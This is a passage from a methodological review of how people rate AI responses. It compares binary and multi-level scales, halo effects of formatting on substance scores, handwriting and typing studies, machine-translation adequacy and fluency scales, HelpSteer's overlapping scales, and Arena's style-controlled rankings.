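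A three-level scale can produce much higher agreement than either version of the Minerva labels. Huang and colleagues had ten annotators with PhD-level training check 12 research reports against criteria drawn from Wikipedia. Two annotators independently judged each of 3,695 report-criterion pairs on a three-level scale, and their kappa was 0.841.

The criteria were narrow, and the guideline defined the middle level, "partial", carefully enough to leave annotators little to decide when choosing it. A report satisfied a criterion if it stated or clearly paraphrased the required fact, including any essential qualification. It partially satisfied the criterion if it covered a substantial part but left out an essential detail. Mentioning the topic was not enough for either level, and annotators could not fill gaps from their own knowledge. In one case, a report on early dungeon games described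 the graphical tiles in one game, which did not satisfy a criterion about the tiles in another.

Huang and colleagues do not report kappa for two levels, so we can't tell whether merging levels would have raised or lowered it. Their result shows that good agreement is possible with a middle level, but not that three levels are better than two, because checking a report for a stated fact is easier than deciding whether an answer has improved.

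Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, had more trouble with a middle level. They built a collection of about 500,000 training examples in five European languages and had pairs of annotators grade samples of it as A (correct and complete), B (generally correct with minor issues), C (major issues) or D (unusable). Annotators often chose B when they were unsure whether a response was an A or a C. Baiamonte and colleagues found the boundary between A and B less stable than the others, so they merged the two grades before calculating agreement.

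They report agreement of at least 0.87 on the remaining three levels for every dataset and language. This is weak evidence about the scale, because they used Gwet's AC2 with quadratic weights and nearly all the ratings were positive. For example, annotators gave an A or B to 96 percent of the responses in the French version of one set of general questions, and AC2 was 0.96. Two people who rated at random with those frequencies would have an AC2 between 0.92 and 0.98, depending on how the other 4 percent divided between C and D.

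The merger may still have been sensible. If the purpose is to remove bad training examples, the important boundary is between B and C, and disagreement over whether a usable response is perfect does no harm. But B also included some responses that one annotator might have called a C, and after the merger those count as fully positive. A yes/no question might have produced more disagreement about these responses, which would have shown which ones needed another look.

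### Changing only the numbers on the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, came much closer to a fair comparison. Twelve graduate students rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six tests covering summaries, open-ended answers, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, and whether two sentences meant the same thing. Each student used all three scales in random order, with the same criteria and about a week or more between sessions on the same test.

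The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is high when scores vary because the items differ and low when they vary because the raters disagree. For scores averaged across all twelve students, it was 0.957 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.941 on 0 to 10, and 0.953 on 0 to 100. Averaging twelve people's scores hides most of their disagreement. Converting these figures to a single rater with the standard formula gives 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, which is closer to what a project with one rater per response could expect.

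The drop in correlation on the 0-to-10 scale came mostly from the six men, whose correlation fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836. The six women's correlation was almost the same on both scales, at 0.933 and 0.932 respectively. With so few raters, this difference may reflect the particular students more than their gender, but it shows how much the apparent effect of a scale can depend on who uses it.

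The best scale also varied with the task. The students were most consistent on the 0 to 100 scale when rating summaries (0.963, against 0.930 on 0 to 5), but least consistent on it when rating open-ended answers (0.862, against 0.899). Each figure is based on 25 items, so small differences may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues emphasise that judge models' scores matched human scores best on the 0-to-5 scale, with a correlation of 0.853, against 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. However, the experiment had no binary scale, and raters could use fractions on all three scales, so someone who wanted to give 73 out of 100 could give 3.65 out of 5. The study therefore tests how people respond to a scale's endpoints, and it can't show how they rate with only two or three options.

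Older research on questionnaires did vary the number of response options, and its results favour finer scales. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 options and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four options did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and the ability to tell respondents apart. Results improved up to about seven options, but with more than ten, people became less likely to repeat their earlier answers.

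These findings apply only partly to rubrics. Preston and Colman measured whether each person's ratings were consistent, not whether different people agreed, and customers can disagree about the same service without either being wrong. Their results are more relevant to clarity, which comes in degrees, than to a rule requiring three bullet points. They still give a reason to doubt that two-level scales are more reliable for every kind of judgement.

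Studies of computer-generated text have broadly similar results. Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, ran six experiments and found that continuous scales, on which raters can choose any point along a line, worked well and had some advantages over scales with separate levels. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, found that ratings were more consistent when people scored several texts against each other on a continuous scale than when they used traditional methods. Like the yes/no questions in *INFOBENCH*, that method changed two things at once, since raters got a finer scale and could compare the texts side by side.

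### How much of the binary advantage survives

The evidence for clear, specific questions is stronger than the evidence for two-level answers. The best result for yes/no questions in human rating was a rise in kappa from 0.284 to 0.532, but it also involved a list of requirements, a rule about strictness and a second look at each response. The best result for a three-level scale, a kappa of 0.841, also involved narrow criteria and detailed rules for each level. Both guidelines replaced a broad judgement of quality with questions that raters could answer by finding something in the text.

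The Minerva study's 0.68 and 0.54 are the only direct figures for pairs of people on the effect of using two levels instead of more. They cover 25 answers and come from merging levels. This evidence is compatible with either a small advantage for binary scales or no advantage. The comparisons with judge models suggest a real difference, but part of it probably comes from how those models use the middle label.

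Yes/no items may also be faster to rate, but these studies don't test that. Qin and colleagues' three experts spent 24 hours in total on the 50 instructions, but the published figure combines the time for both methods.

Higher agreement does not guarantee validity, so scores also need an outside check. Huang and colleagues compared scores built from a judge model's yes/no verdicts with ratings from three experts, who rated the overall quality of each of 72 reports from 1 to 10. A simple count of satisfied criteria had an average rank correlation of 0.597 with the experts' ratings. A more elaborate score, which weighted each branch of the topic equally and rewarded reports that followed a chain of related facts, reached 0.833.

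The verdicts were identical in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from how the researchers combined them. A guideline writer who replaces one overall score with a checklist has to decide how to combine the items, which raters would otherwise do in their heads. A plain count may combine them badly, even if raters agree closely on each item.

### Formatting items

None of these studies compares how well people agree on formatting rules using binary and ordinal scales. All the criteria in *DRBench Pro* concern facts, and the Minerva labels concern whether an answer is true. Sharma and colleagues' instruction-following category covers tone and forbidden topics as well as format. They put clarity and organisation in a separate category, communication quality.

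Baiamonte and colleagues come closest. One of their datasets contains instructions with strict formal rules, such as writing everything in lowercase or using the letter *e* in every word. Some annotators accepted small deviations that others penalized. On a scale from A to D, this means they disagreed about whether one broken rule is a "minor issue" or a "major" one, which the guideline didn't specify.

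A yes/no item would remove the choice between minor and major, but raters could still disagree about whether a small violation counts as a failure. If 59 of 60 words contain an *e*, one rater could answer yes because the writer clearly followed the rule, and another could answer no because one word lacks an *e*. Qin and colleagues told their experts to treat any deviation as a failure, which makes the answer no. A guideline with several levels could also resolve such cases, for example by defining a middle level as one or two violations. For countable rules like this, the instruction on how strictly to judge probably matters more than the number of levels.

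*INFOBENCH* labels every yes/no question as content, language, style, format or number, but pools all five types when comparing the two methods. With the experts' individual answers, other researchers could calculate agreement for each type and get a first answer about format.

The labels would need careful handling, because a question can have up to three of them and "format" includes writing a sonnet or a critique as well as using bullets. For example, the question of whether a text is a critique of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* counts as both content and format. A cleaner analysis would use only the questions about layout, length and structure.

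Even that would show only whether people agree more on formatting than on substance when they rate both with yes/no answers. To find out whether formatting needs a binary scale, researchers would have to give some raters the two yes/no items from the hospital rubric and others a 1-to-5 scale for how well the summary follows the stated format. They would need plenty of near misses, such as a 21-word bullet or three numbered lines, because raters will agree on almost any scale when a summary clearly follows the rules.

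## Experiments on whether raters keep substance and format apart

Scoring substance and format separately helps only if raters judge them separately. Suppose a rater sees that summary B is a paragraph where the prompt asked for bullets, and for that reason gives it a 3 for substance even though its facts are accurate. The formatting fault now lowers both scores. Readers will treat the two scores as separate evidence, so the rubric could mislead them more than a single score would.

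This spillover is called the halo effect, and it is why raters score substance first in the hospital rubric. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, worry most that raters may overestimate the accuracy of fluent writing, because text that is easy to read tends to feel true. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used rating scales based on perception to measure whether text was correct and complete.

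### How an experiment detects a halo

Researchers can test whether raters keep substance and format apart by changing one, holding the other fixed, and checking whether the score for the fixed one changes. A correlation between the two scores isn't enough to show that raters mix them up, because a better model may get both the facts and the format right more often.

Summaries A and B suit this design because they give the same facts in different layouts. Researchers could randomly assign half the raters to each summary and ask only about substance. If A averaged 4.6 and B averaged 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the effect size would be 0.5 standard deviations. The reverse test uses A and C, which share a layout, but C gives the wrong cause. If raters were less likely to say that C has exactly three bullets than to say so of A, the wrong cause would have affected their answers about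 format.

Each rater should see only one version, since someone who sees both may guess the purpose. The same person's ratings can also vary. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which 65 percent of users changed their rating of an item when they rated it again soon afterwards. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, researchers need about 64 independent ratings of each version, and for an effect of 0.2 they need almost 400.

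A gap between A and B can have other causes. Readers may miss a fact in a dense paragraph, which is a drawback of the layout. Raters may also believe they are supposed to count format under substance, which clearer wording in the guideline would fix.

### Ten error types and an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, examined which faults lower an overall score. They collected 900 texts, most from four language models and the rest from human writers. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group of raters marked ten types of error as present or absent and gave an overall score. A separate group gave only an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

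For the formatting item, raters judged whether a response failed to meet any formatting or length requirement in the prompt, so the item measured compliance. The other nine items covered factuality, inconsistency with the request, self-contradiction, relevance, repetition, refusal, fluency, harm, and claims to abilities a chatbot lacks.

Raters agreed least on factuality, with an AC1 of 0.64, and most on refusal, with 0.94. Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, saying that a refusal is obvious while a factual error takes research to find. The 0.94 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because refusals were rare. In the combined ratings, only about 2 percent of responses were refusals, and two people who each flagged 3 percent at random would also reach 0.94.

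To connect the errors with the scores from the separate group, they fitted a regression:

overall score = *c* − *w*₁*e*₁ − *w*₂*e*₂ − … − *w*₁₀*e*₁₀

Each *e* is 1 if the response contains that error and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is the expected drop in the overall score from that error. Lasso regression shrinks the weights and sets the weakest to zero, which left six error types with nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest weight, and factuality and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

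Formatting must be among the six error types with a weight, because the four without one were the rarest and raters found formatting errors more often than those, in about 2.6 percent of responses. The published text does not give formatting's weight. Other researchers could recalculate it from the public data, but the estimate would be rough because only about 23 of the 900 responses had formatting errors.

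Hosking and colleagues told the people who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but didn't tell the people who scored overall quality to do the same. The people who scored quality may have missed the errors, so the small weight on factuality doesn't prove that readers care little about facts.

### Answers swapped in from other prompts

The same experiment included a direct test for halo effects. For some pairs, Hosking and colleagues replaced one response with the same model's answer to a different prompt. For example, a request for a news summary might be followed by accurate instructions for a household task. The swap makes the answer irrelevant, but no less factually accurate and no more self-contradictory.

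Raters noticed the swap and rated the swapped answer lower than the other one over 97 percent of the time. They also mistakenly marked swapped answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though the instructions said that correct but irrelevant information should pass on both counts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick opinion of the whole response and then expect a bad one to contain errors.

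Scores for formatting, repetition and refusal did not get worse, which suggests that people can judge formatting separately even when a response is plainly bad. But the test was easy, because raters often had no formatting rule to apply. The prompt for summaries was just a news article followed by "Generate a summary", and the how-to prompts were plain questions. The swap also couldn't show whether bad formatting lowers the content score, which is the greater danger for summary B.

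### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the responses by instructing the models to sound either authoritative or cautious, and either simple or complex. Raters marked errors in 1,500 new responses without seeing these instructions. Because tone might also affect how many errors a model makes, the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves.

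| Tone | Factual errors found by raters (%) | Factual errors found by researchers (%) | Formatting errors found by raters (%) | Formatting errors found by researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, where raters found the fewest. Ranking the three tones by the raters' error counts would reverse the researchers' order. Raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

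Tone had no significant effect on formatting judgements. Raters flagged cautious answers for formatting more often, but so did the researchers, and the two groups' rates stayed within a few percentage points of each other. Formatting errors were rare in every condition, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and each of their percentages comes from at most 60 responses.

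These figures exclude refusals. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent of responses, and raters then also reported more formatting and relevance errors. A response that declines to write a summary neither follows the requested format nor addresses the topic, so raters can count one refusal as three errors. Rating guidelines can prevent this with an instruction to mark the refusal and skip the other items.

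The models in these experiments, including Falcon, MPT and Llama 2, date from 2023, and their answers differ greatly from those that raters see in 2026. Confident writing may still win people's trust, but the effect could be larger or smaller now. The newer experiments with model responses described below vary the use of lists, length or timing and mostly record which answer people prefer, so they don't replicate the test of factuality.

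### The same essay in different handwriting

Education researchers have studied this problem for about a century. In 1927, a researcher named James had teachers mark four average school essays, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers marked them again with the handwriting reversed. The neater copies scored 9 points higher.

Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined 17 papers that mostly used this design. In nearly all the experiments, markers scored the same text in two versions. The table gives the average effect sizes. The last column shows where an essay from the middle of the class would rank if its score fell by that much, assuming the class's scores follow a normal distribution.

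| Change to the essay | Experiments | Average effect | New position of a middling essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school essays | 5 | −1.03 | 15th percentile |
| Poor handwriting, college essays | 4 | −0.39 | 35th percentile |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | 35th percentile |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | 29th percentile |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | 32nd percentile |

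The average effect across all nine handwriting experiments was −0.76, but the results varied a great deal, which may be partly because markers answered different questions. In five experiments, markers judged the quality of the content, and the effects ranged from −0.94 to slightly above zero. The three largest effects, from −1.10 to −1.30, came from experiments where markers judged writing quality in general or the question was not specified. All three used school essays, so the gap between school and college essays may have more to do with the question than with the writers' age.

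The spelling results are more troubling for a substance scale, because four of the five experiments asked markers to judge content. Misspellings usually lowered the mark, even though they don't make a student's knowledge of history any worse.

The sizes of these effects do not transfer to model responses, because raters never see those in handwriting. Spelling and grammar also differ from layout. Markers gave typed essays lower scores than the same essays in handwriting, so tidier text does not always score higher.

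Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, used a rubric much like the two scales for the hospital summary. Eight raters scored 60 essays by eighth-grade students on the development of ideas, from 1 to 6, and on spelling, grammar and punctuation, from 1 to 4. Each essay appeared in handwriting, in ordinary type, in a font that imitates handwriting, and in ordinary type with the spelling corrected. Two raters scored each version, and no rater scored the same essay twice.

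| Version | Ideas (out of 12) | Spelling and grammar (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.85 | 6.45 |
| Ordinary type | 8.03 | 5.98 |
| Handwriting font | 9.10 | 6.65 |
| Ordinary type, spelling corrected | 8.37 | 6.47 |

Typing an essay without changing its words or correcting its errors lowered its score for ideas by 0.48 standard deviations and its score for spelling and grammar by 0.38. The appearance of the page therefore affected the score for content even though content had its own scale.

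Raters in an earlier study by Russell and Tao suggested some reasons why typed writing scores lower: errors stand out more in type, a typed page looks like a finished draft that the writer should have proofread, and handwriting makes the writer feel more like a person who deserves the benefit of the doubt. Correcting the spelling recovered less than half of the points lost for ideas, and that gain could have been due to chance, so visible misspellings probably explain only part of the drop.

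### Lists and length in model responses

Formatting often accompanies quality in vote datasets such as the one used in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), so researchers need experiments to separate their effects on votes.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came close to changing only the format. They took 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each in a more structured form, such as a list, while changing nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the result back into plain prose, so that both versions were rewrites and the side effects of rewriting wouldn't favour one of them. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Another 100 pairs compared a longer answer with a shorter one in the same way.

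Reward models chose the structured version 89.5 percent of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the longer version only 33.7 percent of the time, so they tended to dislike padding. They were also more consistent about lists than about length. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on about 42 percent of the structured pairs but only 16 percent of the pairs that differed in length.

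The strong preference for lists isn't evidence of a halo effect, because Bharadwaj and colleagues asked judges which response they preferred, and a list may be easier to use. They also told the judges to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which invited them to count layout. A test for a halo effect would use the same pairs and ask only which version is more accurate. The right answer would be "neither", so any lead for the list would show that format had influenced judgments of accuracy.

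Lawyers reacted to length quite differently. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, using instructions about depth, precision and similar qualities. The better document was nearly always longer. To separate quality from length, they kept each excellent document and regenerated the weaker one it was paired with, reversing the difference in length. If the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 1,800.

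Twelve lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, having judged the original versions earlier. The share who preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part linked to length (*L*) and a remainder (*Q*), assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

- before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
- after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

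This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the excellent documents' advantage was associated with length. If the documents had been equally long, lawyers would have preferred the excellent one 57 percent of the time.

The model wrote a new document each time, and 800 more words of legal analysis may contain useful points, so this result does not show that lawyers are fooled by padding. In the other experiment, the shorter answers were lengthened in a way that was supposed to add no information. Together, the results suggest that readers welcome extra length when it might add content and dislike it when it plainly doesn't.

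Yang and colleagues also had lawyers score the original documents with detailed rubrics. The better document scored higher in only 54.2 percent of comparisons, whereas lawyers comparing two documents directly chose it 66.9 percent of the time. The rubrics may have been poor at detecting quality, or they may have kept lawyers from favouring the longer document. The follow-up with reversed lengths used only direct comparisons, so it can't show which explanation is right.

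The way an answer appears on screen may affect how people judge its formatting. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared stored chatbot answers, which appeared all at once, with fresh ones that appeared gradually. The share of thumbs-up reactions was 41.4 points lower for the stored answers. Voters also praised the stored answers' formatting less often, by 7.2 points, but the stated uncertainty was 4.0 points, so this difference could be chance. If it is real, voters' dislike of how the answers arrived also affected their opinion of the layout. Voters chose "clear formatting" as a compliment, so the result concerns presentation quality, not formatting compliance.

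### Which remedies researchers have measured

Training has the best evidence as a way to reduce this bias. All of Russell and Tao's raters had three hours of ordinary training, with sample essays for each level, and the eight described above still gave typed essays lower scores. Four other raters had an extra session about the bias itself, in which they read about earlier research, compared essays in both formats, scored four essays in each format and discussed the differences. Russell and Tao also advised them to keep a mental count of mechanical errors, so that a few conspicuous ones would not seem like many.

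Among these four raters, the gap in the score for ideas shrank from 0.48 standard deviations to 0.03. Graham and colleagues report similar results from an earlier experiment. But four raters are very few, and the change in the gap after training was statistically significant only for spelling and grammar and for the total, not for ideas. The extra session also did not make raters more consistent with each other. On handwritten essays, raters who had the session gave identical scores for ideas 38 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for raters who did not.

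For the hospital summaries, the equivalent would be to show trainees summaries A and B side by side, each with a 5 for substance, and explain why B's missing bullets don't affect that score. Trainees would not learn this from ordinary examples of a 5, a 3 and a 1 if every example had the right format.

Hosking and colleagues have indirect evidence on using different raters for each scale. For almost every type of error, overall scores followed the marked errors more closely when they came from the people who had marked them than when they came from a separate group. Marking errors first therefore seems to influence later scores. Using separate people removes that influence, but a substance rater can still see the layout. Hosking and colleagues did not test whether the separate group's scores were more accurate. Using separate raters also means that two people must read each response, unless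 a program checks the format.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a response into single facts and checking each one, so that smooth writing has less influence on the verdict. They don't test this, and they acknowledge that checking single facts can't show whether a text is coherent. The experiment with swapped answers gives some reason for caution. Its raters answered a separate yes/no question for each error and were told to judge each one independently, but their opinion of one aspect of a response still affected how they judged others. However, they answered all the questions about a response together. Raters might do better if they scored substance for every response in a batch before seeing any formatting questions, and researchers could test this by randomly assigning the order.

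Substance raters could be shown plain text. Removing the bullets from response A makes its layout match B's, so raters can't penalise the difference. Graham and colleagues make the same argument for typing all essays and correcting their errors before anyone marks them. None of the experiments above measured the effect of doing this with model responses. A table of prescribed and administered doses may become unreadable without its columns, so a response like that should keep its layout.

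Changing how a text looks can also make raters read it less carefully. Russell and Tao's handwriting font closed the score gap between typed and handwritten essays, but four of the eight raters complained that it was hard to read, and one wrote that the best they could do was "scan for predictable features". Equal scores can therefore come from careless reading, so anyone who strips the formatting from long responses should check that raters still find errors planted in the text.

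Organizers of a rating project can measure the halo effect of formatting on substance scores without a separate study. They can add pairs of responses with the same content but different formatting to the normal workload, send each version to different raters, and compare the average substance scores. They can also plant factual errors in both versions to test whether a tidy layout makes raters miss them.

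## What large collections of ratings show

Experiments on format usually cover a few hundred responses, but translation contests, AI companies and voting websites have collected thousands or millions of ratings. Researchers have used these to study how people weigh content against format. The ratings show which qualities occur together and which responses people prefer, but they rarely show why, because nobody varied content or format while holding the other fixed. Most collections also record whether people liked a layout, not whether a response followed a stated formatting rule.

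### Adequacy and fluency in machine translation

Machine translation researchers were scoring substance and form separately long before today's chatbots existed. Judges gave each translated sentence two scores. Adequacy measured how much of a reference translation's meaning the sentence kept, from 5 (all) to 1 (none), and fluency ranged from 5 (flawless English) to 1 (incomprehensible). Fluency is closer to presentation quality than to formatting compliance, since nobody gave the translation systems a rule about form.

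In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) tested these scales during an annual contest between translation systems. More than 100 people made over 81,000 judgements. They scored sentences, and also ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, or of a short phrase within a sentence, from best to worst. Some items went to several judges, and a tenth of the items went to the same judge twice.

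| Task | Agreement between judges | Kappa between judges | Kappa for one judge, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, 1 to 5 | 40.0% | 0.250 | 0.537 |
| Adequacy, 1 to 5 | 38.0% | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Fluency scores, converted to rankings | 52.0% | 0.281 | 0.535 |
| Adequacy scores, converted to rankings | 53.8% | 0.307 | 0.544 |
| Ranking sentences | 58.2% | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Ranking phrases | 69.3% | 0.540 | 0.738 |

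Ranking sentences looks much better than scoring them, but part of the gap arises because ranking has three possible outcomes (better, worse or tied) and scoring has five. When the scores are converted to the same three outcomes, the advantage of ranking shrinks to between 0.07 and 0.09.

The kappas for the five-point scales may also be too high. Callison-Burch and colleagues set chance agreement at one in five, which assumes that judges used every level equally often. If 5, 20, 35, 30 and 10 percent of the scores fell on the five levels, chance agreement would be 26.5 percent, and kappa for fluency would drop from 0.25 to 0.18.

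Judges agreed with themselves about twice as well as with each other, so much of the disagreement probably came from different personal standards. The guidelines didn't explain how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors separate one level of fluency from the next, and many judges made up their own rules of thumb.

Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended replacing the scales with ranking. Ranking was also faster, taking 20 seconds per sentence rather than 26, although the 26 seconds produced two scores. The campaigns moved to ranking, but agreement stayed low. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) reported that judges were inconsistent even when they saw the same pair of translations twice. In the 2013 campaign, kappa for ranking Czech-to-English translations was 0.244, no better than for the fluency scale in 2007. A ranking also doesn't show whether the judge based it on meaning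 or fluency.

### Why the two scores rose together

Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that people have trouble telling adequacy from fluency, and wrote that "the distinction might be false". Their evidence was that systems with high adequacy scores usually had high fluency scores too. Across twelve sets of translations, the rank correlation between systems' average scores on the two scales ranged from 0.71 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.89.

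Such correlations would appear even if no judge ever confused the two qualities. Suppose some systems are better than others on both scales, each system's average adequacy equals its average fluency, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 across systems. Within each system, sentence scores also have a standard deviation of 0.8 on each scale, but a sentence's deviation from the average in adequacy is unrelated to its deviation in fluency. The correlation between the two scores of single sentences is then 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.64), or 0.5, and the correlation between system averages is close to 1.

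The same person gave both scores on the same screen, so a halo effect may well have added to the correlation, but the totals can't show how much.

The two scales did sometimes rank systems differently. On German news, the University of Catalonia's system scored higher than Edinburgh's for adequacy (0.536 against 0.508) but lower for fluency (0.512 against 0.536). Differences this small could be due to chance, but a combined score would have made the two systems look almost identical.

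### Marking errors in place of scores

Later translation campaigns also had judges mark errors instead of choosing a level. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a judge highlights each error, assigns it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and rates how serious it is. A formula then turns the errors into a score, commonly with a penalty of 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

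Assigning each error to only one category makes judges less likely to penalize the same error twice. If a translated incident report names a pharmacy label as the cause instead of a nurse's chart, the judge records one major accuracy error and doesn't lower the fluency score. Having judges highlight errors also makes it possible to tell whether two judges who disagree saw different errors or rated the same error differently, which isn't clear from scores of 3 and 4 on an adequacy scale.

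The total can still hide what went wrong. Five minor grammatical errors add the same penalty as the false cause, so judging substance requires looking at the categories. In a method called error span annotation, judges highlight errors and rate their seriousness without categorising them, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. This takes less effort but doesn't separate accuracy from fluency.

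MQM doesn't remove the halo effect either. A judge may look harder for errors of meaning in a clumsy translation, or skim a smooth one. Accuracy and fluency errors would then rise together for reasons unrelated to the translation systems.

### Overlapping scales in HelpSteer

Datasets for training chatbots also use separate scales for different qualities. *HelpSteer* (2023) contains 37,000 samples that annotators in the United States scored for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), describes each level of its scales, from 0 to 4.

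A response earns a 4 for helpfulness if it is completely aligned with the spirit of the prompt. It earns a 4 for correctness if it is accurate, omits no necessary detail, contains nothing false and completes the task. Both scales therefore cover task completion. The false cause in summary C would lower both scores, as it would on the overlapping scales that Cui and colleagues used. The two scores would correlate strongly even if raters applied both definitions carefully, so a strong correlation isn't evidence of a halo effect.

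It's less clear where raters should record B's missing bullets. One rater could give B a 3 for helpfulness, because there is "still some room for improvement". Another could also lower the correctness score, reasoning that three bullets were part of the task. Neither scale describes a response whose substance is right but whose format is wrong.

Verbosity and complexity are different because a high score on either is not necessarily good or bad. HelpSteer used these scores to train a model that lets users choose how long and how complex its answers are. A low verbosity score means that a response is short, but doesn't show whether it stayed under 20 words per bullet. Guideline writers could treat presentation in a similar way by having raters record how much of a feature a response has, then judge in a separate item whether that suits the user.

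*HelpSteer2* also lets raters mark how confident they are about correctness, with an option for when they couldn't verify key information. Without that option, a correct answer and one that was too hard to check would get the same score if the rater found no errors in either.

### How Chatbot Arena adjusts votes for style

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. In 2024, the site's operators added style to the calculation, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes:

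P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g* × *d*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' strengths, *d* is the difference in some feature of style between the two answers, and *g* is how much that feature helps. The four features in the published version are length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. To calculate each *d*, LMSYS first divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens (word pieces) count as far apart and answers of 500 and 520 as nearly equal. It then normalised these differences to put the features on a comparable scale.

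| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With length, lists, headers and bold text all in the regression, an answer that is one unit longer on the normalised scale beats an equally strong opponent 56 percent of the time. An answer with one more unit of lists wins only 51 percent of the time. When LMSYS analysed the same votes without length, the coefficient for lists more than tripled. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included part of the effect of length.

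That change is also a reason to be cautious about the length coefficient of 0.249. If longer answers tend to be more complete and the regression doesn't measure completeness, that coefficient will include some of the benefit of completeness. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

The regression estimates a separate strength for each model, so the style coefficients depend on whether a model does better than usual against an opponent when its answer is unusually long. They don't simply reflect that good models write long answers. But an answer may be unusually long because it contains more relevant information, and then voters would be rewarding substance.

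Adjusting for style moved some models a long way in the overall ranking.

| Model | No adjustment | Length | Markdown | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS adjusted for length alone and eight when it adjusted for Markdown alone, even though length had the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends on the coefficients, the style of its answers, and how close its rivals' scores are. The adjusted ranks are a useful warning that style could account for much of a model's position, but they don't isolate substance, because adjusting for length also lowers the scores of models whose longer answers contain more of what the user needed.

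Arena later added emojis and tone to the regression, using a language model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, which Arena attributed to users who asked a chatbot to roast them. The regression treats tone as style whether voters had requested it or just happened to like it.

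Arena still uses style control in 2026 and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that in August 2025 it made the ranking without style control the default for search, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added corrections for two biases unrelated to layout in the votes it collects by turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Those voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies in the chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time.

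### How a preference for lists gets into training

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examined the same tastes in the people and models that supply preferences for training, and found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and several leading reward models strongly favoured answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. This preference isn't necessarily a bias when the features occur naturally, since careful answers may also be carefully laid out. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs are better evidence on whether the preference is a bias, at least for lists.

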